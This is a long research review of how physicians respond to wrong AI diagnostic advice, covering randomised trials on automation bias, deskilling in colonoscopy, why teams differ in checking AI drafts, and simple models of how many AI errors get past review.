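Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model on physicians in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports on 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

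Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half were offered the unmodified recommendations, and the other half were offered a set with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

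| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The main outcome was the reasoning score, which gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Accounts of the trial differ because some report the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses instead. For example, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) gives the physicians' first-choice accuracy as 76% and 90%.

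Both rows understate the effect of the wrong advice, because they average over all six cases and only three contained errors. If the physicians did as well as the control group on the three cases with sound advice, they averaged about 62% on the other three by either measure. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the wrong advice, and the effect on those who did may have been larger still.

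Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Physicians might have done just as badly if they had read the same recommendation in a textbook or heard it from a senior colleague. If so, the trial measured the effect of misinformation, not automation bias. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups were offered advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether some of it was wrong.

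Settling the matter would require a trial in which another group received the same errors under a human colleague's name. If those physicians resisted the errors better, the AI label would be part of the problem. Gaube and colleagues made this comparison in a 2021 experiment. Sánchez reports that incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This supports the objection, although doctors' trust in AI may have changed since then.

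Testing whether the errors left physicians worse off than working alone would require a group with no advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, had such a group. Physicians who saw a model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher than those without advice (confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8). If correct advice helped Qazi's control group by a similar amount, about a third of the 14-point gap would be a benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

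Wrong AI advice is just as dangerous to the patient if the doctor would also have believed it from a colleague. But that possibility affects the choice of remedy, because teaching doctors about AI may achieve little if they have trouble with plausible wrong advice in general.

### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

Some doctors who agree with a wrong AI would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to count them. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant listened to all 260 consultations and generated possible diagnoses for each, but displayed them in only 140.

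The AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the physician could see it, and the physician gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). Where the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the physician still gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%).

The comparison with hidden suggestions suggests that the AI caused only part of the 57%. About 70% of the matching mistakes would probably have happened anyway, because doctors often get the same cases wrong as the software. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the true effect of seeing the wrong suggestion could be nothing or very large. Overall, the assistant helped. After adjustment, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.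 Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the paper's listed affiliations.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used each doctor's own first answer as the control. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. After committing to an answer, they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

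The published counts also show how the physicians did when the AI was wrong, which was the case for 92 of their 736 answers.

| | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 answers) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92 answers) | 52% | 34% |

Comparing only the right-hand column, as Dratsch's design does, gives a gap of 56 points. But 21 of those points were present before the physicians saw the AI's answers, because the questions it got wrong were also harder for them. Correct advice accounts for about 16 points and wrong advice for about 18. Dratsch and colleagues chose which cases got wrong suggestions, so differences in difficulty may explain less of their 60-point gap, but correct suggestions must still account for some of it.

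The 34% interception rate is close to the 25% to 35% in Biro's simulation, but the two measure slightly different things. Most of the physicians whose final answer was wrong had started with a wrong answer, which the AI simply didn't help them correct. Of the 48 answers that were right before the physician saw wrong advice, 31 stayed right.

Physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of the AI's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they thought none did. Hospitals hope reviewers will read the evidence, and here reading it may have misled some of them. It is also possible that physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing read its citations more generously.

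An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a systematically biased model reduced accuracy from that baseline to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Doctors also reject correct advice. In Chanda's study, physicians switched to the AI's correct answer in only 110 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult written cases. Physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

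### Higher stakes and contrary evidence

A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 tested whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements, in medical information written by GPT-4o. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which suggests that clinicians do not check most carefully where an error would do most harm.

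One possible reason is that reviewers have to decide how carefully to read before they know whether the text contains an error. High stakes may make them more careful, but they still have to find the false sentence and know enough to recognise that it is false. The result fits Biro's simulation, where physicians missed a child's ketoacidosis about as often as a misspelt medicine. The 15.8% is lower than Biro's interception rates, but one study tested juniors and the other tested primary care physicians on different material, so the comparison is poor evidence of which kind of review is weaker.

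Doctors may also find it hard to learn from results that contradict the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) reports two experiments with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

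| | Drug that works (105 physicians) | Drug that does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" sensitivity | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating, "high" and "low" | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices helped make the false labels come true. At the rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because more of the "high" patients received a drug that worked. A physician who counted recoveries without allowing for treatment would have thought the AI was right.

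In the second experiment, the physicians' error is harder to excuse, because the drug did nothing and they still rated it almost the same as the drug that worked. To discover that it didn't work, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But they followed the AI and left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they missed much of the evidence against its advice.

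Vinas and colleagues caution against applying this result directly to practice. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, and they may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. Deferring to it could have been reasonable at first, but is harder to defend after 60 patients.

No group received the same labels from a human source, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too. In fact, Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern in internet volunteers, using a classification they hadn't explicitly described as AI-based.

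The Thai radiologists may well have learned their chest X-ray tool's usual mistakes, as they said, because a radiologist can recognise a false mark by looking at the image. Vinas's physicians could not identify individual false labels and could only infer the error from recovery rates across many patients. A clinician using a sepsis warning is in much the same position.

### Experience and training

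Experience clearly helped Dratsch's radiologists, although only five were in the most experienced group. It helped less in Vinas's experiments, where the physicians had worked for 13 and 11 years on average but still behaved much like the lay volunteers. Years of reading mammograms teach a radiologist what a suspicious mass looks like, but they are little help with an invented disease. Experience therefore probably protects doctors to the extent that it lets them judge the case for themselves.

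Students have little of that knowledge. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

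Cusacovich and colleagues found a similar pattern among qualified physicians. The weakest quarter gained about 35 points from the assistant, and the strongest quarter gained nothing. But the researchers ranked the physicians by their performance without AI in the same study. A physician who had bad luck in those consultations would land in the weakest group and then seem to improve with the assistant, so the true difference is probably smaller.

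Qazi's trial can't show whether AI literacy training reduces automation bias because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had been trained. Untrained physicians might have scored much lower, or the same. Ashoo's claim that training made no difference in the trial is therefore unsupported. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested an additional safeguard.

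### Differences between individual doctors

The averages hide large differences between doctors in some of these experiments, but not in all. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists had a mean accuracy of 19.8% on wrong suggestions, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Each of them saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points even if they were all equally able. The study therefore gives little reason to think that some of them were much better than others at resisting bad advice.

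Qazi's preprint reports a standard deviation of 42.5 points for first-choice diagnosis scores in the group with planted errors. Scoring each answer as 0 or 100 gives roughly that figure, so it describes the spread among answers rather than among physicians.

Vinas's first experiment offers better evidence. The physicians treated 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points, where chance alone would produce about nine. Some physicians must have treated nearly all of these patients and others very few, even though they had the same instructions and the same AI. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this one's reliability explained how often they gave the drug. A hospital might therefore learn little about who is likely to follow wrong AI advice by surveying staff about their trust in AI.

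In Chanda's study, 37 of the 46 physicians did better after seeing the AI's answers, eight did the same and one did worse. Those are net results over 16 questions, and each physician saw only two wrong AI answers on average, far too few to tell who was good at rejecting them.

None of these experiments compares teams. Participants answered individually, and the researchers didn't study whether people from the same department responded similarly. The results show that doctors with the same instructions can respond very differently to the same advice, but not whether a department's habits can make its members' responses more alike.

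### From experiments to wards

Wrong advice is far more common in most of these experiments than it should be in a hospital. It made up 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set and half of those for Qazi's treatment group. Doctors may therefore be less vigilant on a ward than in these experiments or Biro's simulation, but far fewer errors could still reach patients. If 30% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers accept 80% of those, 24 errors get through in every 100 suggestions. If only 1% are wrong, at most one can get through, even if nobody checks.

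Whether the advice helps overall also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Chanda's study, correct advice raised accuracy by about 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 18. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would have to be wrong almost half the time for physicians to do better without it. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't in medicine.

Doctors on a ward also have help that the experiments leave out. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can question the patient again, ask a colleague, order a test or wait for the next morning's blood results, any of which may expose an error the doctor accepted at first. The physicians in Qazi's study could look things up but couldn't examine patients.

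But they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while the breast radiologists at Urbanside spent less than three. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote that time pressure would probably worsen errors from automation bias.

Most of the language models in these experiments are also out of date. Qazi, Cusacovich and the *npj Digital Medicine* study used versions of GPT-4o, and Chanda used Llama-4 Scout. Newer models make fewer mistakes. Dratsch's result doesn't depend on any model because the researchers made up the suggestions. But radiologists who have since worked with real AI tools may trust AI suggestions more or less than his participants did in 2023.

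The experiments are also short, and reliance on AI may change over months of use. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel for growths. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% for the examinations they did without AI. Patients or seasons may have differed between the two periods, but the result raises the possibility that reviewers lose some of the skill they need to catch the AI's errors.

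Results were more favourable in MASAI, a large Swedish trial in routine care that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If readers had often overlooked cancers because the AI left them unmarked, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds, but there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Readers in MASAI may still have made some errors by following the AI, as Taib's readers did, but the AI evidently helped them find enough other cancers to make up for those errors.

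## Why one team checks and another only approves

In the experiments, each doctor worked alone when responding to AI advice. On a ward, managers decide how much time a review gets and what the software displays, and colleagues influence what counts as a proper check. Differences in any of these could make one team's reviews thorough and another's nominal.

### Time and productivity targets

Comparing a draft with its source takes longer than reading the draft. A clinician who reads about 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds to read a 300-word draft once, before opening the medication list or replaying any audio. The simulated editing described earlier averaged 4.5 minutes a note, which would add an hour and a half to a clinic of 20 patients. If the timetable leaves 20 minutes for checking, most of it won't happen, even if policy requires it.

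Clinicians need time to check properly, but they may have the time and still not check. Lack of time fits the behavior of the breast radiologists at Urbanside, who had little time per case and dismissed most marks at a glance. The lung radiologists were also overworked, but they checked. The physicians in Qazi's trial had far more time per case and still did badly when the advice was wrong.

Productivity targets can use up the time that AI saves. If managers respond to a new AI scribe by booking two more patients into each clinic, the saved minutes go to those patients instead of to reviewing drafts. This explanation is plausible, but none of the cases compares teams with different targets.

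Research on computer alerts, an older kind of automated advice, suggests that workload is only part of the problem. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed both time pressure and alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. One is overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of picking out the informative alerts. The other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. More time per draft might relieve overload but would probably do little for a clinician who has stopped noticing the request to review.

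### Whether the source is within reach

Urbanside's lung radiologists could check the AI's output against a CT scan, which gave them far more information than the single X-ray the bone-age radiologists had. Similarly, ward staff can check an AI scribe's draft more easily when each sentence links to the audio than when they have only the draft.

The children's emergency department trial allows a closer comparison because the same clinicians reviewed drafts that contained both types of error. They caught most of the unsupported additions, which a check against the record could reveal, but far fewer of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, which could seem correct even when checked against the record. The errors also differed in other ways, so access to a clear source may not fully explain the difference in detection.

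Differences in how thoroughly teams check diagnostic advice come partly from the clinicians' own knowledge. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) point out in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that clinicians tend to consult AI about problems at the edge of their expertise, where they are least able to judge the answer.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a target more often when it is rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in one trial in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

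Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with 14 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' ordinary screening work, which raised the share of images with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary screening.

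The two readings differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers. One took place at work and the other in a laboratory, where a false alarm had no consequences for a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher at work, which would have reduced the misses there. The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy.

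Wandering attention is only one possible mechanism. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An AI draft does too, so the reviewer decides when to stop looking. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that people stop sooner when targets are rare, and often answer that there is no target without having looked at it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some misses to a habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. An "approve" button could encourage the same habit.

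These experiments concern rare cancers and shapes, not rare AI errors, but they suggest that reviewers would catch a smaller share of a more accurate AI's errors. Care could still become safer, because fewer errors would get past review in total. At the laboratory miss rates, reviewers would miss 16 errors if 1,000 drafts contained 100, and three if they contained ten.

The rarity of AI errors is a poor explanation for why teams using the same tool on similar patients check its output differently, because errors are equally rare for each team. It better explains changes over time, and may partly explain why radiologists rejected fewer of the lung-clot tool's flags after the first year.

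### Trust, feedback and a survey of checking

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, how much of their AI-drafted text they checked. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for letters and discharge summaries. They said they verified an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Individuals differed widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points.

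The 70% is a share of outputs, not of text, and clinicians may have skimmed the rest. They also estimated the figure themselves, and people tend to overstate good habits. Most of these clinicians used public chatbots, and only about one in five knew of any hospital guidance, so the survey mostly describes what people do without a required review.

Clinicians who trusted AI text more tended to report checking less of it. The rank correlation was −0.31, on a scale where 0 means no such relationship and −1 means checking always fell as trust rose. Clinicians who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who hadn't, a difference of 10.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 20.5).

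People who check more find more errors, so seeing an error may be a result of careful checking rather than its cause. Some of the 20 users who had never seen an error may have missed one. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with trust. Checking little may lead clinicians to trust the tool, rather than the other way around.

When nobody tells clinicians what they missed, signing a draft with an unnoticed error feels the same as signing a correct one. A clinician who checks lightly may therefore think the software is nearly always right, which gives them a reason to check even more lightly.

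Feedback can also be lopsided. Breast radiologists see false marks all day, but if they dismiss a mark that was a cancer, months or years may pass before anyone finds out, and they may never hear about it. They therefore learn from daily experience to see marks as a nuisance.

Feedback doesn't always help. In Vinas's study, physicians saw every patient's outcome and still trusted meaningless labels. To learn from a missed error, a clinician probably needs to see the draft, the source and the difference between them.

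### Other checkers and local habits

People may check less when they expect someone else to check too, as the less experienced nurses in the 82-nurse simulation apparently did. Something similar could happen with an AI-drafted discharge summary if the doctor expects the pharmacist to check the medicines and the pharmacist assumes the doctor already has.

Working with AI can also remove a colleague who might have objected. Hunton and colleagues argue that clinicians who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague lose the raised eyebrow or follow-up question that might have made them think again. Their article is a commentary, and they didn't test this.

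Local norms may explain why teams with the same policy behaved differently across the Sydney wards and across the five UK hospitals with a mandatory surgical checklist. Shared leadership may explain the broader participation at one of the two Auckland hospitals. These comparisons can't confirm either explanation, because the teams also differed in their patients, staffing and workload, and neither leaders nor norms were assigned at random.

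In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, suggests that clinicians may agree with the AI because they would have to defend overruling it if something went wrong. A department head can influence which choice feels safer by asking every doctor how they checked the AI's output, since doctors would then have to defend agreeing as well.

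### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who no longer practises a task may become worse at noticing when the AI does it badly. The best-known evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). After four centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. On the days without it, endoscopists at all four centres found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before AI was introduced, though the published counts show that the size of the fall varied.

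| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Endoscopists there may have had more skill to lose, or their rates in the first period may have been high by chance and then returned to normal. Each centre had between 110 and 201 examinations in each period, so chance could also explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others.

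Critics have proposed other causes for the overall fall. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

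Another result from the study supports the critics. In the same months, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, also below the overall rate of 28.4% before they began using AI. Something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI, although this smaller gap could be due to chance.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, and found no lasting loss of skill.

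| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The odds ratio between the first and last periods for the experienced group was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so they may have temporarily searched less carefully without losing the ability.

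Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation" in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish paper. If AI reliably spots growths, endoscopists may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do next. They argue that this becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills endoscopists need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should follow.

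Some skills become unnecessary. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Years later, he says, they rarely need to open it. The comparison works less well for reviewing AI output, because a hospital that relies on a clinician to catch the AI's errors still needs that clinician to recognise them.

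### When light review makes sense

A clinician who doesn't check every line may be using limited time well. Suppose a draft contains 30 statements and the clinician has a minute, which is enough to compare six of them with their sources. Six chosen at random would cover a fifth of the draft. But if the six statements about medicines, allergies and follow-up contain 70% of the serious errors, checking those six would cover that 70%.

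Full review also takes more time per error as the AI improves. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error and each draft takes three minutes to review, clinicians spend an hour reviewing for each error present. If one draft in 1,000 does, they spend 50 hours, and patients might benefit more if clinicians spent that time on their care.

This defence depends on clinicians knowing where errors are likely to be. The dropped "null" in "null demyelination" was in a test result, which a reviewer concentrating on medicines could easily have skipped. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no risky sentence to check. The *npj Digital Medicine* study also gives little reason to assume that clinicians automatically check the highest-stakes content most carefully.

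Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that the Romanian survey can't distinguish selective review from complacency. They call for independent reviews of the documents, and for measurements of attitudes, checking and workload before and after a tool is introduced. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which passages each clinician compared with a source, and whether an independent reviewer found errors in the passages they didn't compare.

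If clinicians are choosing well which passages to check, the ones they skip should contain few serious errors, and checking should increase when a patient takes dangerous drugs or when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the software makes. If they are complacent, checking should decline for risky and safe passages alike, and the skipped passages should contain serious errors about as often as the rest. Total review time can't distinguish the two, because a clinician can spend the same 40 seconds comparing doses or skimming.

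### Two hypothetical wards

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two wards use the same AI scribe under the same policy. Each produces 100 drafts a week, five of which contain a serious error. Ward A allows three minutes to review each draft, or five hours a week, and discusses missed errors every Friday. Ward B allows 30 seconds per draft, or 50 minutes a week, and gives no feedback.

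One draft on each ward says that a patient should continue a blood thinner, although the consultant said to stop it before an operation. On ward A, the doctor has time to read the draft, open the consultant's plan and correct the line. The doctor on ward B has 30 seconds, which isn't enough to read the draft's 300 words, and signs after seeing the name of a drug the patient does take. The surgical team later postpones the operation, but nobody tells the doctor why.

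Suppose the software makes five serious errors in every 100 drafts, which is a week's work for each ward. Ward A's clinicians catch three and hear about a fourth from the pharmacist at the Friday meeting, so the error rate they see is close to the true one. Ward B's clinicians catch one, so they may believe that the software is wrong only 1% of the time. A 30-second check then seems reasonable, and they have little reason to ask for more time.

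Even if these wards were real, the comparison couldn't show whether the time or the meetings made the difference. The hospital would also need some wards with three minutes and no meetings, and others with 30 seconds and weekly meetings. It would need several wards of each kind, because one unusually careful senior nurse could account for the result on a single ward.

### How strong the evidence is for each cause

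The table ranks the causes by the strength of the evidence that they affect the quality of checking. None of the studies it draws on tested a single cause by changing it in only some of the teams reviewing the same AI output.

| Cause | Best evidence | Compared between teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | Repeated laboratory experiments and one study in a breast-screening service, with some contrary results | No |
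| Reliance on another checker | A randomised simulation, but only among less experienced nurses | No |
| Access to the source | Different interception rates for two types of error in one trial | Yes, in radiology departments with different tools and tasks |
| Local norms and leadership | Large differences under the same policy | Yes, for medication checks and surgical checklists, without isolating the cause |
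| Loss of skill | Two colonoscopy studies with different results | Four Polish centres, where chance could explain the differences |
| Lack of feedback | One survey, in which cause and effect could run either way | No |
| Too little time | Observed working conditions and interviews | Only alongside other differences |
| Productivity targets | Argument | No |

The ranking might look different if it measured how well each cause explains the gap between two teams. The rarity of errors has the best experimental support but affects both teams alike. Local norms would explain the gap much better, but their effect is hard to separate from other differences between wards. Time ranks low mainly because researchers haven't isolated its effect, which a hospital could test fairly easily by changing the minutes allotted per draft.

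## How many errors get through, and how a hospital can measure it

The number of AI errors that get past review depends on the number of outputs (N), the share of outputs that contain an error (e), the share of outputs that clinicians compare with the source (v), and the share of errors that clinicians find and correct when they make that comparison (d).

Counting one error per faulty output, there are N × e errors to begin with. If errors are equally common in the outputs clinicians check and the ones they don't, a share v of the errors is in checked outputs, and clinicians correct a share d of those. The interception rate is therefore v × d, and the number of errors that get through is:

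N × e × (1 − v × d)

Two hypothetical teams use the same AI scribe. In both, 2% of drafts contain an error, and clinicians correct 80% of the errors in the drafts they check. One team checks 90% of its drafts and the other checks 10%.

| For every 1,000 drafts | Team checking 90% | Team checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 20 | 20 |
| Errors in drafts that someone checks | 18 | 2 |
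| Errors corrected | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Errors that get through | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| Sign-off rate | 100% | 100% |

The fractions are long-run averages. The 10% team lets through more than three times as many errors, and the sign-off log is identical.

The two teams' interception rates, 72% and 8%, average 40%, but that figure can mislead. Suppose the team with the 8% rate handles 3,000 drafts and the other handles 1,000. The 4,000 drafts then contain 80 errors (60 and 20), of which clinicians correct 4.8 + 14.4 = 19.2, or 24%. If the busiest teams have the least time to check, as seems likely, a simple average will overstate the share of errors a hospital's review catches.

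Better software can matter more than better checking. Halving the software's error rate to 1% would cut the 90% team's surviving errors from 5.6 to 2.8, while checking every draft would cut them only to 4. The 10% team would have to check two-thirds of its drafts to get the same reduction as from halving the error rate. This assumes that d stays at 80%, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

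### Changing the assumptions

Clinicians may choose to check the drafts most likely to be wrong. If the 10% of drafts that a team checks contain 40% of the errors, the team intercepts 32% of errors instead of 8%. The v in the formula should then be the share of all errors that are in checked drafts, which is much harder to measure than the share of drafts checked.

Reviewers can spot some errors without checking a source, such as the Dutch scribe's statement that a patient "reports no fun". If plain reading catches 20% of the errors in unchecked drafts, the share of all errors caught rises from 8% to 26% for the team that checks 10% of its drafts, but only from 72% to 74% for the team that checks 90%.

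A hospital can't tell from an interception rate why errors get through. A team that checks half its drafts and corrects 80% of the errors in them has a rate of 40%, and so does a team that checks every draft and corrects 40% of the errors. More time might help the first team. The second is already opening the source but missing discrepancies, so it probably needs a clearer display or reviewers who know the subject better.

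### When two checkers miss the same errors

In this example, a team that checks everything still misses a fifth of the errors, so a hospital might add a second check. If each checker catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 80% of the 20% that the first missed, leaving 4% of the original errors. If both miss exactly the same errors, 20% still remain.

Hiding the first checker's answer from the second helps, but doesn't make their misses independent. Suppose half the errors are easy and everyone catches them, while each checker has a 60% chance of catching any of the others. Each checker then catches 80% of errors overall. Two checkers who never speak to each other would still both miss 40% × 40% = 16% of the hard errors, or 8% of all errors. That is twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates (20% × 20%), just because some errors are harder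 to catch than others.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The experimenters ran each version through a million tests. Versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

The paper is about using a language model as a second check on a clinician's diagnosis. Clinicians and models can make errors in the same cases, even though they fail for different reasons. Clinicians get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models make up facts and can change their answer when someone reorders the same information. But a model trained on doctors' writing may have learned their habits of thought, and the cancers that radiologists find difficult on mammograms are also difficult for AI.

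### An audit of shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a model. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan for a set of cases without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen beforehand, and place each case in one of four cells. The numbers below come from the paper's hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases.

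| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). In the example, both are wrong in 15, about twice as many. The share of cases that both get wrong is called the double-fault rate.

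The same table is also useful when the clinician checks the model. The clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 60 of the 75 (80%) where the model is wrong, which are the cases where a reviewer needs to catch an error. The 80% is for a clinician working unaided, and one who sees the model's answer first may do worse.

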